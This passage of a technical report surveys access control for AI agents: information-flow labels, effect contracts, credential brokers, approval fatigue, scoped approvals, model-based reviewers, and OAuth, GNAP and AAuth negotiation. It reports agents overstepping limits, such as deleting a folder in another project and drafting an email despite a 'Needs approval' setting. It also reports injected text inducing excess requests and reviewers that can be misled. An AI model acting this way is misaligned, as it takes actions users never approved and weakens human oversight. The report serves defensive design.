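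Writing the plan first works best when the plan doesn't depend on what the agent finds. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls solves it whatever the data contain. Sending Alice a quarterly summary is data-independent, but completing the tasks on today's to-do list isn't, because the agent has to read the list before it can choose its tools.

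Fides, a system from Microsoft, keeps the usual loop in which the model chooses one step at a time. It labels everything the model has read. Once untrusted text enters the model's working memory, the policy can block consequential actions such as sending mail outside the company. To avoid blocking too much, Fides stores untrusted results in variables that the planning model can pass on without seeing their contents. If the planning model needs a fact from a variable, a second model without tools extracts it in a fixed format, such as a number or a yes or no.

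On AgentDojo, Fides stopped every attack when suitable policies were on. Under enforcement, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent loop with GPT-4o and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. Both models are old, but the larger gain with o1, the stronger of the two, suggests that better models make better use of the hidden variables. With the policies off, Fides's added complexity reduced task completion by 6.3%. Attacks then succeeded against every design, including Fides, so hiding text from the model was not enough without a check on the resulting action.

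Even a short answer can settle an important decision. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a workflow that asks a source whether a draft is approved for release outside the company. Limiting the answer to "yes" or "no" leaves no room for a planted instruction, but a false "yes" would still release the draft. The system must also check that the source has the right to approve the release.

Fides and AgentBound also make different assumptions about what can be trusted. Fides assumes that tool descriptions are truthful and that labels on data sources are correct. AgentBound assumes that a server's description may be deliberately false, but it doesn't track data through the model. Using both makes sense for a deployment with third-party tools and confidential data.

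### How a restriction gets lost

Each of these checks can work correctly while the deployment as a whole allows something the accountant never approved, as when the policy to send one summary to Alice becomes a credential for any mail. Zhou and Zhang give a condition that rules this out:

α(*E*(*M*(*P*))) ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧

Here *P* is the approved policy, and *M*(*P*) is the credentials and checks that implement it. *E*(*M*(*P*)) is the set of effects that those controls allow. The function α translates those effects into the policy's terms, for instance by matching an email address to Alice. ⟦*P*⟧ is the set of effects that the policy permits. In words, the controls must allow only effects that the approved policy permits.

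Suppose there are only two documents, the summary and the ledger, and two recipients, Alice and Bob. That makes four possible messages, and the policy permits one of them.

| Controls | Messages they allow | Condition met? |
|---|---|---|
| Credential for sending mail | summary to Alice, summary to Bob, ledger to Alice, ledger to Bob | no |
| The same, and a gateway that checks the addressee | summary to Alice, ledger to Alice | no |
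| The same, and the gateway also checks the attachment | summary to Alice | yes |
| No mail at all | none | yes |

The last row meets the condition because the condition concerns only excess access. A team also has to test that the permitted message gets through.

Software can check the condition automatically only if the policy and tool descriptions are written in a sufficiently simple formal language, α includes every resource that a call might touch, and the agent cannot bypass the controls. If α represents Bob's address as Alice's, the check will approve the wrong message.

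Wei and Xiong warn that when a request passes through several systems, one that can't express a restriction may drop it and allow more than the policy's author intended. They propose that each message between systems carry four items: a label for the data, a digest (a short fingerprint) of the governing rules, the version of the grant, and a sequence number that reveals repeated messages. A receiving system could then detect a missing rule, and investigators could trace where it was lost. Neither MCP nor A2A includes these fields as standard.

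### Effect contracts

To compare a tool call with a policy, the enforcement point has to know what the call can do. An effect contract supplies this by listing what the call may read, disclose, change and spend. Zhou and Zhang propose such contracts as a direction for research. For the finance assistant's tools, they might contain:

| Call | Reads | Discloses | Changes | Spends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
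| Read the Q3 ledger | Q3 ledger | – | – | – |
| Create the summary | – | – | one new file | – |
| Send the summary to Alice | summary | summary to Alice | sent-mail folder | – |
| Pay an invoice | invoice | payment details to the bank | ledger and bank balance | the invoice amount |

Contracts help when a tool's behavior changes but its name doesn't. Suppose a new version of the mail tool passes every attachment to an outside translation service. The assistant makes the same call with the same arguments, so a permission to send the summary to Alice still matches. But an updated contract also lists the disclosure to the translation service, so the enforcement point blocks the call until someone allows that disclosure.

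A contract can be wrong in two ways. If it lists effects that the tool never has, it blocks useful work, and if it omits an effect, the check misses it. Wei and Xiong therefore require contracts to err on the long side:

Effects(*c*) ⊆ κ(*c*)

where Effects(*c*) is what call *c* actually does and κ(*c*) is what its contract lists. This caution has a cost. If the mail provider will certify only that its tool can send anything to anyone, the contract has to include a message to Bob, and the enforcement point must refuse even the message to Alice.

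Each contract would carry a signature and apply to one version of a service, so an old contract couldn't authorize a new version. Neither measure ensures that the contract describes the service accurately. If outsiders can't inspect the service's code, whoever writes its contract has to rely on documentation, observed behavior and comparisons between versions.

### AGAC: granting effects instead of tools

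Wei and Xiong build their model, AGAC (short for Agentic Access Control), on these contracts. Under AGAC the accountant doesn't give the assistant permission to use the mail tool. The accountant grants an effect, the disclosure of this summary to Alice, and the assistant may use any tool whose contract stays within the grant. The model has five parts, which the paper calls planes:

| Part | Question it answers | For the finance assistant |
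|---|---|---|
| Grant | Which effects has the accountant allowed? | read Q3, create one file, disclose the summary to Alice |
| Plan | Which effects would this plan have? | a local analysis fits, but an outside service doesn't |
| Delegation | Who else acts, and with how much authority? | a helper may read Q3 and disclose nothing |
| Flow | Where may the data go? | the summary keeps the ledger's restrictions |
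| State | Is the permission still valid and unused? | the one message hasn't gone out yet |

A call has to pass all the tests that apply, and the system repeats them when the call runs because the plan may have changed. Wei and Xiong prove five results, each of which holds only under stated assumptions:

| Result | Main assumptions |
|---|---|
| An agent that receives delegated authority never gets more than the original grant. | Grants carry valid signatures, and every effect passes a check. |
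| Text that the agent reads can't add to what the grant permits. | The same |
| Every effect that occurs is within the grant. | Contracts omit nothing, and every effect passes a check. |
| Agents that share a budget can't exceed it. | A common record reserves each amount in a single step and refuses requests when it is unavailable. |
| A series of checks loses no restriction. | Labels and rules keep their meaning from one system to the next. |

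The proofs are short. If *C* is the set of granted effects, the third result follows from

Effects(*c*) ⊆ κ(*c*) ⊆ *C*

The contract guarantees the first step and the enforcement point guarantees the second. Nearly all the difficulty is in making those guarantees hold. The theorems are still useful because a team that can't meet an assumption learns which protection it has lost. For example, if one of the assistant's tools has no enforcement point, that tool can have effects outside the grant, however good the other checks are.

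Wei and Xiong specify AGAC but haven't measured it in operation. They compare it with 55 existing systems and find none that covers all five parts. The comparison fairly describes a fragmented field, but it is weak evidence for the model because they defined the parts themselves. Some components exist. For example, cA2A, the proposed addition to A2A, verifies narrowed credentials in about 0.22 milliseconds per handover between agents. Nobody has yet shown what it would cost to write and maintain contracts for all the tools a company uses, and Wei and Xiong acknowledge that this cost could keep people from using the model properly.

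### Keep credentials with a broker

All these checks can be bypassed if the agent holds a credential that works without them. An assistant with the mail service's key in its memory could use the key from a script, without going through Progent. A planted instruction could also cause the assistant to include the key in a message, and the recipient could then use it from anywhere.

The risk is common because programs often keep their keys in environment variables, settings that other software on the same computer may be able to read. In the manifests that Bühler and colleagues generated, 79.6% of servers needed to read such variables. One developer replied that the permission should cover only the exact variables the server uses.

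A credential broker, which Wei and Xiong call a custodian, keeps the keys outside the agent. For the finance assistant it would work like this:

1. The assistant asks the broker to send the summary to Alice, and supplies no key.
2. The broker compares the request with the accountant's grant.
3. If the request fits, the broker makes the call with its own copy of the key, or issues a credential that works for this call only.
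4. The assistant receives the result.

Because the agent never has the key, it can't reveal it. If the mail service accepts only the broker's credentials, every message also has to pass the broker's check, so the agent can't use a script to avoid it. Two of the systems that Zhou and Zhang review use this separation. MiniScope passes on an agent's requests without showing the agent the reusable credentials. SUDP ties the user's approval to a standard description of one operation, and its custodian carries out only an operation that matches that description.

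The second step is essential because a broker that added the key to every request it received would be another confused deputy, and the assistant could email Bob as easily as if it held the key itself. The broker also has the keys to every tool, so an intruder who took it over would gain more than one who took over a single agent. AGAC's guarantees assume that no intruder takes over the broker.

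## Decide who approves a request

A broker refuses any call that the grant doesn't cover. That is usually right, but sometimes the finance assistant needs something the accountant didn't foresee, such as last quarter's ledger for a comparison. Somebody then has to decide whether to give an approval, which explicitly allows a sensitive action or widens a grant. The agent's explanation of why it needs access isn't enough to justify approval, because hostile content can induce an agent to ask for too much.

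### Four deciders

The decision can come from a standing rule, the user, a designated reviewer or a model. Which one to use depends mainly on whether anyone can undo the action, how sensitive the resource is and how much harm a delay would cause.

| Decider | Suitable requests | Typical delay | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing rule | frequent, low-risk and easy to describe, or never acceptable | none | covers a case its author didn't foresee |
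| User | dependent on what the user wants, and within the user's own rights | until the user looks | approves without reading |
| Designated reviewer | irreversible, highly sensitive or affecting other people | often hours | knows too little about the task |
| Model | too many and too varied for rules, with limited or reversible effects | seconds | misjudges the risk |

If someone can state a limit exactly, a rule is safer than a model. *Janus* (2026) describes a system that checks and records an agent's actions before they take effect. In tests, a model stayed within its lending mandate when its instructions included the rule. Without the rule, it approved three loans outside the mandate, and six after the researchers supplied a missing unit for the amounts. A fixed check refused all six. In further runs with an approver that always said yes, the check refused 41 excessive loans but allowed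 seven others to be paid because the model had understated the request.

### Approval fatigue

People pay less attention to requests as they answer more of them, an effect called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most of the prompts probably concern safe commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

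In a more direct test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own systems, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic published the result to support replacing prompts with a model. Still, the decline suggests that people who answer dozens of requests a day may become less likely to refuse dangerous ones.

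Poor approval prompts make user review less reliable. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files. Some reports involved both problems.

A history of approvals is weak evidence of trust. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure. But people who approve actions automatically can still be watching the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically more often than others, but also interrupted the agent more often.

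In the simulations in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), reducing the number of approval prompts helped only if the remaining ones concerned the actions that mattered. Some systems ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step, an option *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) discusses. The rejection rates for Claude Code suggest that people do examine plans, but approving a plan doesn't settle what happens if the agent later changes it.

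### How "always allow" outlasts the decision

Suppose the assistant asks to email a draft to Alice, and the accountant, tired of prompts, clicks "always allow". Many systems record this as permission to use the mail tool for any message to anyone, even though the accountant considered only the draft to Alice. A month later, the assistant can send the ledger to Bob without asking.

Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule for shell commands by June 2026. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. Anthropic also found that 62% had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed.

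OpenAI has seen the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of internal users allowed every command beginning with "python".

Software that generalizes from a single answer can make a similar mistake. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test with simulated users in which a rule based on one decision didn't always suit a later case. A standing rule is safer if the person who creates it can see and choose which requests it covers.

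### ConLeash: choosing how far an approval reaches

Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, present ConLeash, which offers this choice for MCP tools. It describes each call by four properties: where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does, such as reading, writing or deleting. Each property has an order from narrow to broad. For locations on a computer, the order is

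exact file ⊑ its folder ⊑ the whole computer

where ⊑ means "is no broader than". For effects, permission to read is narrower than permission to read and write. A call *c* falls within an approved boundary *b* only if it does so on all four properties:

*c* ⊑ *b* ⇔ source(*c*) ⊑ source(*b*) ∧ destination(*c*) ⊑ destination(*b*) ∧ sensitivity(*c*) ⊑ sensitivity(*b*) ∧ effects(*c*) ⊑ effects(*b*)

For each call, ConLeash then works as follows:

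1. A language model translates the call into the four properties.
2. Ordinary software refuses the call if it breaks a prohibition the user has set.
3. If an approved boundary covers the call, it runs without a prompt.
4. Otherwise, the user sees a few options of increasing breadth, and a lasting choice becomes a new rule.

Suppose the assistant asks to read the Q3 ledger. The accountant could allow that file, the Q3 folder or all of 2026, and chooses to allow reading in the Q3 folder. Later calls would turn out like this:

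| Later call | What exceeds the boundary | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read another ordinary file in the Q3 folder | nothing | runs |
| Read the Q2 ledger | source | asks |
| Read a Q3 file marked as sensitive | sensitivity | asks |
| Delete the Q3 ledger | effect | asks |
| Send the Q3 ledger to an outside address | destination and effect | asks, or refuses if the accountant has forbidden it |

ConLeash also tracks sensitive data from one call to the next, so compressing a sensitive file doesn't make it safe to send. No approval can override the user's prohibitions.

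Li and colleagues first tested ConLeash on 984 sequences containing 3,538 calls, which a language model had generated from the descriptions of 13 real servers. ConLeash made the right decision for 98.2% of calls. It allowed 98.3% of harmless calls without a prompt and caught 99.4% of those it should have stopped. It was weaker at enforcing users' prohibitions. It blocked 86.4% of the violating sequences that used a single server and 73.9% of those that used several. Only two sequences involved finance, and neither included an overreaching request.

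The researchers derived the correct answers by simulating ConLeash's own decision procedure, so the scores measure how reliably ConLeash applies its own boundaries, not whether users would choose the same boundaries.

The second test replayed 50 work sessions from six developers at two companies. Of 1,435 calls, 291 crossed a boundary, and ConLeash detected 278 of them (95.5%). An "always allow" permission for the whole tool detected none, and Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model judges each action, detected six. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with auto mode favors ConLeash, because auto mode looks for dangerous actions and has no record of what the user approved earlier. The difference can still matter. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder in another, and auto mode allowed it as an ordinary file operation.

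Sixteen people tried the system in one-hour video sessions with a researcher. Each did three tasks with ConLeash and three with the usual prompt, which offers allow, deny or always allow. In four of the six tasks, the agent eventually went beyond the request. Participants granted a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the usual prompt, but the ConLeash permissions all had boundaries. Earlier approvals covered 41.9% of calls, and 15 of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash. The main results don't include how often participants refused the excessive requests, which matters more for security than their preferences.

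In three more tasks, participants wrote prohibitions in plain language, and ConLeash enforced 45 of the 48. The prohibition "Don't touch my photos" was too vague. ConLeash can't limit an approval to a period such as today, so another control has to make approvals expire.

The delay of 8.2 milliseconds per call that the paper highlights covers only the rule check. Translating the call takes another 4.69 seconds, or nearly eight minutes over 100 calls, unless the system can do it in advance. If the model translates a call wrongly, the rule check can reach the wrong decision.

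### Predicting the user's answer

Another way to reduce prompts is to predict what the user would say. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, recruited 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each answered 20 questions about sharing data, with four possible answers: "always", "yes, but ask next time", "no, but ask next time" and "never". Five of the questions included data that the task didn't need.

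The answers varied with the subject, the tool and the sensitivity of the data. Participants chose "always" for 55.6% of entertainment requests but 22.2% of financial ones. Older participants gave fewer lasting permissions, and people who knew more about AI and used it more also shared more data. When the assistant made mistakes, fewer participants let it share data automatically.

Most participants shared too much. They shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed the task needed it, and more than a third of the time even when they recognized that it didn't.

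Wu and colleagues then built a predictor that gave a language model each participant's background and earlier decisions, along with recommendations based on people who had answered similarly. Its results were:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 85.1% |
| Wrongly granted, among requests the person refused | 15.2% |
| Wrongly refused, among requests the person allowed | 14.8% |
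| Correct when the model was highly confident | 94.4%, covering 25.9% of requests |
| Correct without any earlier decisions | 66.9% |
| Correct with decisions from one to four earlier queries | 77.7% |

Participants had allowed 69.3% of the requests in the test, so always answering yes would have been right more often than the predictor was when it had no earlier decisions to use, but it would also have granted every request they refused. The predictor did worse than average on finance, where it was right 81.5% of the time and refused 28.3% of the requests that people allowed. For payment details, it was right only 59.1% of the time.

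The test also left out the hardest cases, because it used only the "always" and "never" answers. In more than half of all answers, people asked the assistant to check again next time. For those requests, even an accurate prediction would take away a choice the person wanted to keep.

### A prediction is not an approval

A prediction is evidence of what someone would allow, but it doesn't count as approval, which requires the right to allow the request. That requirement applies to a predictor just as it does to the source in Zhou and Zhang's example of releasing a draft. For example, a model might correctly predict that the accountant would let the assistant send the payroll total to Alice, but the message is still unauthorized if company policy doesn't let the accountant share payroll with her.

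The accountant can delegate some decisions in advance, but only those the accountant is entitled to make. For example, a rule might let the model approve requests to read earlier ledgers when its confidence is high, and send every other request to the accountant. The model's answer under this rule counts as an approval because someone entitled to decide has authorized the procedure.

Past approvals are also a risky training target. If users click yes on 97% of prompts, a predictor that approves every request will match them 97% of the time without blocking any requests.

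### Models as approvers

Two large developers now use models that judge both an action's risk and what the user wants. In OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, a second agent reviews requests to act outside the sandbox, an environment that restricts file and network access. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the main agent keeps the same limits and only the reviewer changes. Trębacz and colleagues prefer a separate reviewer because an agent under pressure to finish a task may treat the need for approval as an obstacle.

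In the team's illustration of internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses seven. Codex finds a safer route after four of the refusals and stops to ask the user after the other three. In tests with artificial cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of actions in which an agent went too far. The team also found ways to mislead the reviewer and warns against treating it as a guarantee of security.

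Anthropic's auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. Of these, it blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked six that it had allowed. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. Auto mode goes back to asking the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

These results make a good case for using a model instead of a tired person to check routine coding commands, but they don't show that a model is better than an attentive reviewer who sees three requests a week. The model missed 11% of clearly dangerous commands, which would be far too many for payments. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

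Users should also know when a model is deciding whether to approve a request. *How Agents Ask for Permission* reports that in mid-2026 the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though the user had selected "Needs approval". The chatbot had inferred permission from the user's request. Users could prevent this only by blocking the action or disconnecting the tool.

### Approvals that an agent cannot start

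Microsoft engineers built the system in *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure*, which bars agents from starting requests that need several people's approval, to manage cloud networks. It has three tiers:

| Access | Duration | What an agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and diagnosis | indefinite | read directly |
| Changes to settings | up to 8 hours | act only through a playbook |
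| Changes to production that need several approvers | one operation | nothing, since it can't start the request |

A playbook is a fixed sequence of steps that people have reviewed and tested. The engineers trust playbooks more than agents because an agent can respond differently to the same input and can be manipulated by text it reads. They apply the ban no matter how well an agent has performed.

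The ban makes the agents less useful. An agent can diagnose a fault and recommend a playbook, but if the repair needs approval from several people, a person has to start the request. The agents also need an active session from the person they act for, so they can be unable to handle incidents after hours. The paper doesn't measure how long repairs waited or how many the ban prevented. It reports no unauthorized changes in eight months, but the agents had no direct write access to production, so this doesn't show how much the ban helped.

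Adding approvers doesn't help much if none of them reads the request. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous requests. If two people each caught that share, and their lapses were independent, at least one would object to only about 25% of dangerous requests.

### Who decides for the finance assistant

The accountant's firm could divide the decisions this way:

| Request | Can anyone undo it? | Sensitivity | Cost of waiting | Who decides |
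|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read another ordinary file in the Q3 folder | nothing changes | low | frequent interruptions | standing rule |
| Run a script that checks totals in its own workspace | yes | low | frequent interruptions | model, or the accountant if the model refuses |
| Read the Q2 ledger for a comparison | nothing changes | medium | the summary is late | accountant |
| Send Alice a corrected summary | no | medium | Alice relies on a wrong figure | accountant |
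| Send the summary to an outside auditor | no | high | usually small | finance director |
| Read the payroll ledger | not once the assistant has read it | high | one figure is missing | payroll manager |
| Pay an invoice | rarely | high | perhaps a late fee | standing rule, which always refuses |

The last row limits how much access the assistant can be given. If the invoice is urgent, two authorized people can pay it themselves without giving the assistant access to the payment tool.

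The firm also has to decide what happens when nobody answers an approval request. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that the software around an agent never answer one automatically. If the finance director is on holiday, the message to the auditor should wait or go to a named deputy.

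## Let the agent request access and negotiate its terms

A deputy standing in for the finance director can judge only what a request contains. If the assistant asks for "database access", the deputy has to guess how much it needs and for how long. If it asks to read one table for ten minutes, the deputy can check or change each term.

### Three activities called negotiation

"Negotiation" can mean that an agent asks for a permission it lacks and an authority answers, or that two sides exchange offers until both accept the terms. It can also mean that two agents agree on which of their capabilities to use together, such as which of several services one will perform for the other.

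An agent can gain access by requesting a permission, whereas agreeing on a service gives neither agent access to anything. An exchange of offers can then change the terms of that access several times. Level 5 requires a request and an outside decision on it. Further rounds of offers are optional, and the authority has more power in them because only it can issue a credential, though the agent can turn down an offer.

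### From a refused call to a short-lived credential

Suppose the Q3 ledger has entries in euros, and the accountant wants a single total in the firm's own currency at the treasury department's month-end rates. Those rates are in treasury's database, which the assistant's grant doesn't cover. The finance director has already set a ceiling for the task. For treasury's database, it allows only reading the exchange-rate tables, for up to an hour in total. The procedure is then:

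1. The assistant tries to look up a rate. The database refuses and names the missing permission.
2. The assistant looks for a good enough plan within its current grant. It could leave the euro amounts unconverted, but the accountant asked for one total, so no such plan exists.
3. It submits a request that names the operation, the resource, the purpose and the duration.
4. Ordinary software outside the agent compares the request with the ceiling, before any person or model considers the purpose.
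5. If some of the request is within the ceiling, whoever has the right to decide grants that part, narrows it further or refuses.
6. The assistant accepts the offer, sends a revised request or reports that it can't finish.
7. If it accepts, a broker obtains a credential that carries the agreed terms and expires with them. The log records the request, the offer and the decision.

The assistant doesn't know which table has the rates, so it asks for the whole database for a day. Treasury's reviewer makes a much smaller offer:

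| Term | Request | Ceiling | Offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | read and write | read | read |
| Resource | whole treasury database | exchange-rate tables | the table of Q3 month-end rates |
| Purpose | convert euro entries for the Q3 summary | quarterly summary | convert euro entries for the Q3 summary |
| Duration | 24 hours | 60 minutes in total | 10 minutes |

Every valid offer *O* has to satisfy

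*O* ⊆ *R* ∩ *C*

where *R* is what the agent requested and *C* is what the ceiling allows. The overlap here is reading all the exchange-rate tables for an hour. The reviewer reduces that to what the task needs, and the assistant accepts, reads the rates and converts the entries. If the ten minutes run out first, it has to ask again, and the time it has already used counts towards the hour.

The assistant could have made a better first request if it had seen the table names. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorizing limited exploration first, because choosing a plan may require less access than carrying it out. They also want approval screens to show what extra access a request would allow and whether a less intrusive alternative exists.

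Sharma and Grossman give AC4A four modes for handling a refusal. The agent can ask the user for the permission, skip the action, propose permissions and wait for confirmation, or set the permissions itself and try again. They consider asking or skipping the most secure when the user writes the permissions by hand. Letting the agent set its own permissions provides no security beyond a log, and it isn't negotiation because nobody outside the agent decides.

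### A request that the ceiling forbids

The table has no rate for 30 September. The assistant calculates a likely value from the days on either side and asks for one minute of write access to treasury's table to enter it. The purpose is honest and the request is small, but the ceiling allows only reading. *R* ∩ *C* is empty, so the software refuses without making an offer. Even if the accountant clicks "approve", the write fails. The assistant can report the gap, and someone in treasury can enter the official rate.

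Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, give this rule a formal basis. They write the permissions active at time *t* as

*P*ₜ = *P*ₜ(proposed) ∩ *B*

where *B* is a ceiling that the user fixes when issuing the grant. The system can always reduce the active permissions. It can increase them only if conditions in the grant are met, and the result never extends beyond *B*. They prove that no effect goes beyond a ceiling the user issued, provided that every protected effect passes a check, each request covers everything the action will really do, delegated permissions never exceed a ceiling, and the agent can't alter the monitor that does the checking.

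The agent's record doesn't affect the ceiling either. An assistant that has completed fifty summaries without error may deserve quicker approval for reading rates. But evidence of success that the assistant can produce itself can't support a tighter security guarantee than *B*. Zhang and Zhang argue that a tighter guarantee would require something the agent can't produce, such as an independent evaluator or a fresh signature from a person.

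Only a new grant can replace *B*, and the finance director has to issue new grants sparingly, because if the director raises the ceiling every time the assistant reaches it, the ceiling works as just another approval prompt.

### MCP's step-up flow

MCP has a standard procedure for requesting a missing permission, called the step-up authorization flow. It begins when a client, the software that connects the agent to a server, makes a call with a token that is valid but too narrow:

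1. The server refuses and lists the scopes that the operation needs.
2. The client combines those scopes with the ones it requested earlier.
3. It sends the combined list through the OAuth flow again, where the user can approve or refuse.
4. It repeats the call with the new token and gives up after a few failures.

Under the Model Context Protocol's July 2026 specification, clients that act for a user should attempt this flow. When a server refuses an operation, the refusal should list every scope the operation needs, so that the user isn't prompted repeatedly for a single action.

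The second step prevents a practical problem. WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, written by a software company that implemented the flow, describes an infinite loop. The company's server followed the security advice to ask only for the scopes each operation needed, but the client didn't add them to the ones it already had. At the time, the specification didn't say whether clients should merge or replace scopes. If one server offered the firm's ledgers, rates and files, the two approaches would produce these tokens:

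| Call | Scopes if the client replaces them | Scopes if the client combines them |
|---|---|---|
| Read the ledger | ledgers | ledgers |
| Read the rates | rates | ledgers, rates |
| Read the ledger again | ledgers, after another approval | ledgers, rates |
| Create the summary | files | ledgers, rates, files |

Combining scopes ends the loop, but the assistant's access grows with each request. By the last call it can still read the rates, which it no longer needs. If the token expires and the client renews the combined list, the leftover access returns. Taken literally, the rule also combines all the scopes the client has requested, so any that the user refused would reappear in the next request.

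The flow therefore covers the request in step 3 of the procedure above but not the expiry in step 7. A scope also has no standard place for a purpose or duration. A deployment that relies on step-up can still reach Level 5, but must add a ceiling, expiring permissions and a way to drop scopes after use.

Step-up doesn't check whether anyone is watching the agent. WorkOS's *MCP* (2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to delete a production database using a token with administrator scope, which a user approved three hours earlier. The scope is sufficient, so the call goes ahead. A separate OAuth extension lets a service demand a recent login, but MCP hasn't adopted it. WorkOS sells login software, so it has a commercial interest in pointing out this gap, though its comparison of the two specifications is easy to check. It recommends that an approval for a destructive action work once,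 expire quickly and apply only to one user and one exact set of arguments. Otherwise an agent could get approval for something harmless and use it for something else.

### Asking once for the whole job

Repeated step-up requests interrupt both the user and the task. *OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows* (Jia and Peng, 2026) proposes that the agent work out in advance which scopes its plan needs. Each tool's description would list the scopes it requires, though MCP doesn't standardize this. The agent would collect them, remove duplicates and any scope that a broader one already covers, and make a single request to each authorization server.

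For the finance assistant, one approval could cover the ledger, the rates and the summary, which would also keep it from stopping halfway because a permission is missing. But the assistant learned it needed the rates only after it opened the ledger, so it couldn't have included them in its first request. Jia and Peng accept that agents must still handle refusals while they work.

They also name two risks. The first is that the agent holds every permission from the start and keeps them all after the last step, so they recommend exchanging the token for a narrower one after each step and revoking it at the end. The second is that users may approve a long list without understanding it, so they recommend grouping permissions by step on the consent page. Wei and Xiong set a stricter standard: "An approval a principal cannot parse is not an approval." They interpret the evidence on phone permissions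 as showing that people stopped understanding the prompts long before they stopped paying attention to them.

The proposal is a draft from two engineers at Huawei, and it includes no measurements. An agent will often need both a single request for the steps it knows beforehand and step-up requests for access it discovers it needs during the job.

### Structured requests in OAuth and GNAP

A scope such as "treasury:read" can't express most of the terms in treasury's offer. OAuth has had a more detailed format since 2023, in an extension called Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396). The client sends a list of objects, each with a type that determines which other fields it may contain. The extension defines common fields for actions, kinds of data, locations and specific items, and each service can add its own. The assistant's accepted terms might look like this, with the last two fields defined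 by treasury:

```
type:        treasury-rates
actions:     read
datatypes:   month-end rates
identifier:  2026-Q3
minutes:     10
purpose:     convert euro entries for the Q3 summary
```

The authorization server has to reject an unknown type or an object that doesn't fit its type, so it can't silently ignore the ten-minute limit. It returns the granted details with the token, so the client can check whether it received less than it requested. The database must still enforce those details on every call. To get different terms, the client starts another request.

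GNAP, the Grant Negotiation and Authorization Protocol (RFC 9635), keeps the request open instead. It became a published standard in 2024 and is a separate protocol from OAuth, although its access descriptions look much the same. The exchange for the finance assistant would be:

1. The assistant sends the authorization server a description of the access it wants, together with its public key.
2. The server issues a token, refuses, or asks for some interaction, such as having the accountant log in and approve.
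3. While the request is open, the server gives the assistant an address and a special token for continuing it.
4. The assistant can use these to check for a decision, change the access it wants or cancel.
5. Any access token the server issues states the rights it carries, which may differ from the request. By default, it works only with the assistant's key.

GNAP makes it easy to replace a request for a whole database with a request for one table without starting again. Whoever runs the authorization server still has to decide what a reasonable offer is, how many times an agent may revise its request, and where to set the ceiling on access.

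### AAuth and missions

AAuth is a newer protocol in which the agent can also answer questions about its request. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) gives every agent its own signing key and introduces a "person server", which represents the user or organization the agent acts for. The latest draft, numbered 11, is dated 25 September 2026. It is an individual's proposal to the internet's main standards body that no working group has adopted, and it expires on 29 March 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

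An agent can begin by proposing a mission, a plain-language description of the intended work with optional lists of tools and resources. The finance assistant might propose to summarize the Q3 ledger, convert the euro entries and send the result to Alice. The accountant can ask questions or edit the text before approving it. The person server then computes a SHA-256 fingerprint of the approved mission, and tokens for the work carry that fingerprint, so nobody can later attach them to a different text.

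When the assistant needs the rates, the exchange continues:

1. The assistant asks treasury's service for access and receives a signed description of the access it would need.
2. It passes this description to the person server, with a justification.
3. The person server compares the request with the mission and the log of earlier requests, and may ask the accountant.
4. If the accountant asks, "Why do you need the whole database?", the assistant must explain, submit a changed request or withdraw. A narrower request needs a new signed description from treasury.
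5. If the accountant agrees, the person server issues a token. Alternatively, treasury can run its own access server, which applies treasury's policy before it issues the token.

Hardt requires a limit on the rounds of questions and recommends five. Tokens don't renew automatically. When one expires, the assistant has to get a new description from treasury, which can then reduce or refuse access.

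The idea of a mission comes from the military. *AAuth Mission* (Hardt, 2026), an exploratory draft from April, compares it to mission command, in which a commander sets the objective and constraints and lets the unit choose how to proceed. The analogy suggests firmer constraints than a mission now provides. The agent can use approved tools without asking, but nothing in the protocol enforces the list of them. The agent may also get access to resources outside the approved list if the person server allows it.

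The agent can also propose an update that broadens the work. The person server may accept the update on its own or ask the person. Once the update is accepted, the server evaluates requests against both the original mission and the update. A mission therefore informs decisions but doesn't set a ceiling on access. Because missions are written in prose, two servers could also interpret "convert the euro entries" differently, with only one allowing the agent to read last year's rates. To reach Level 5, the firm would need a separate ceiling that neither the assistant's updates nor the accountant's approval could change.

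| | What a request can state | How the agent changes it | Status |
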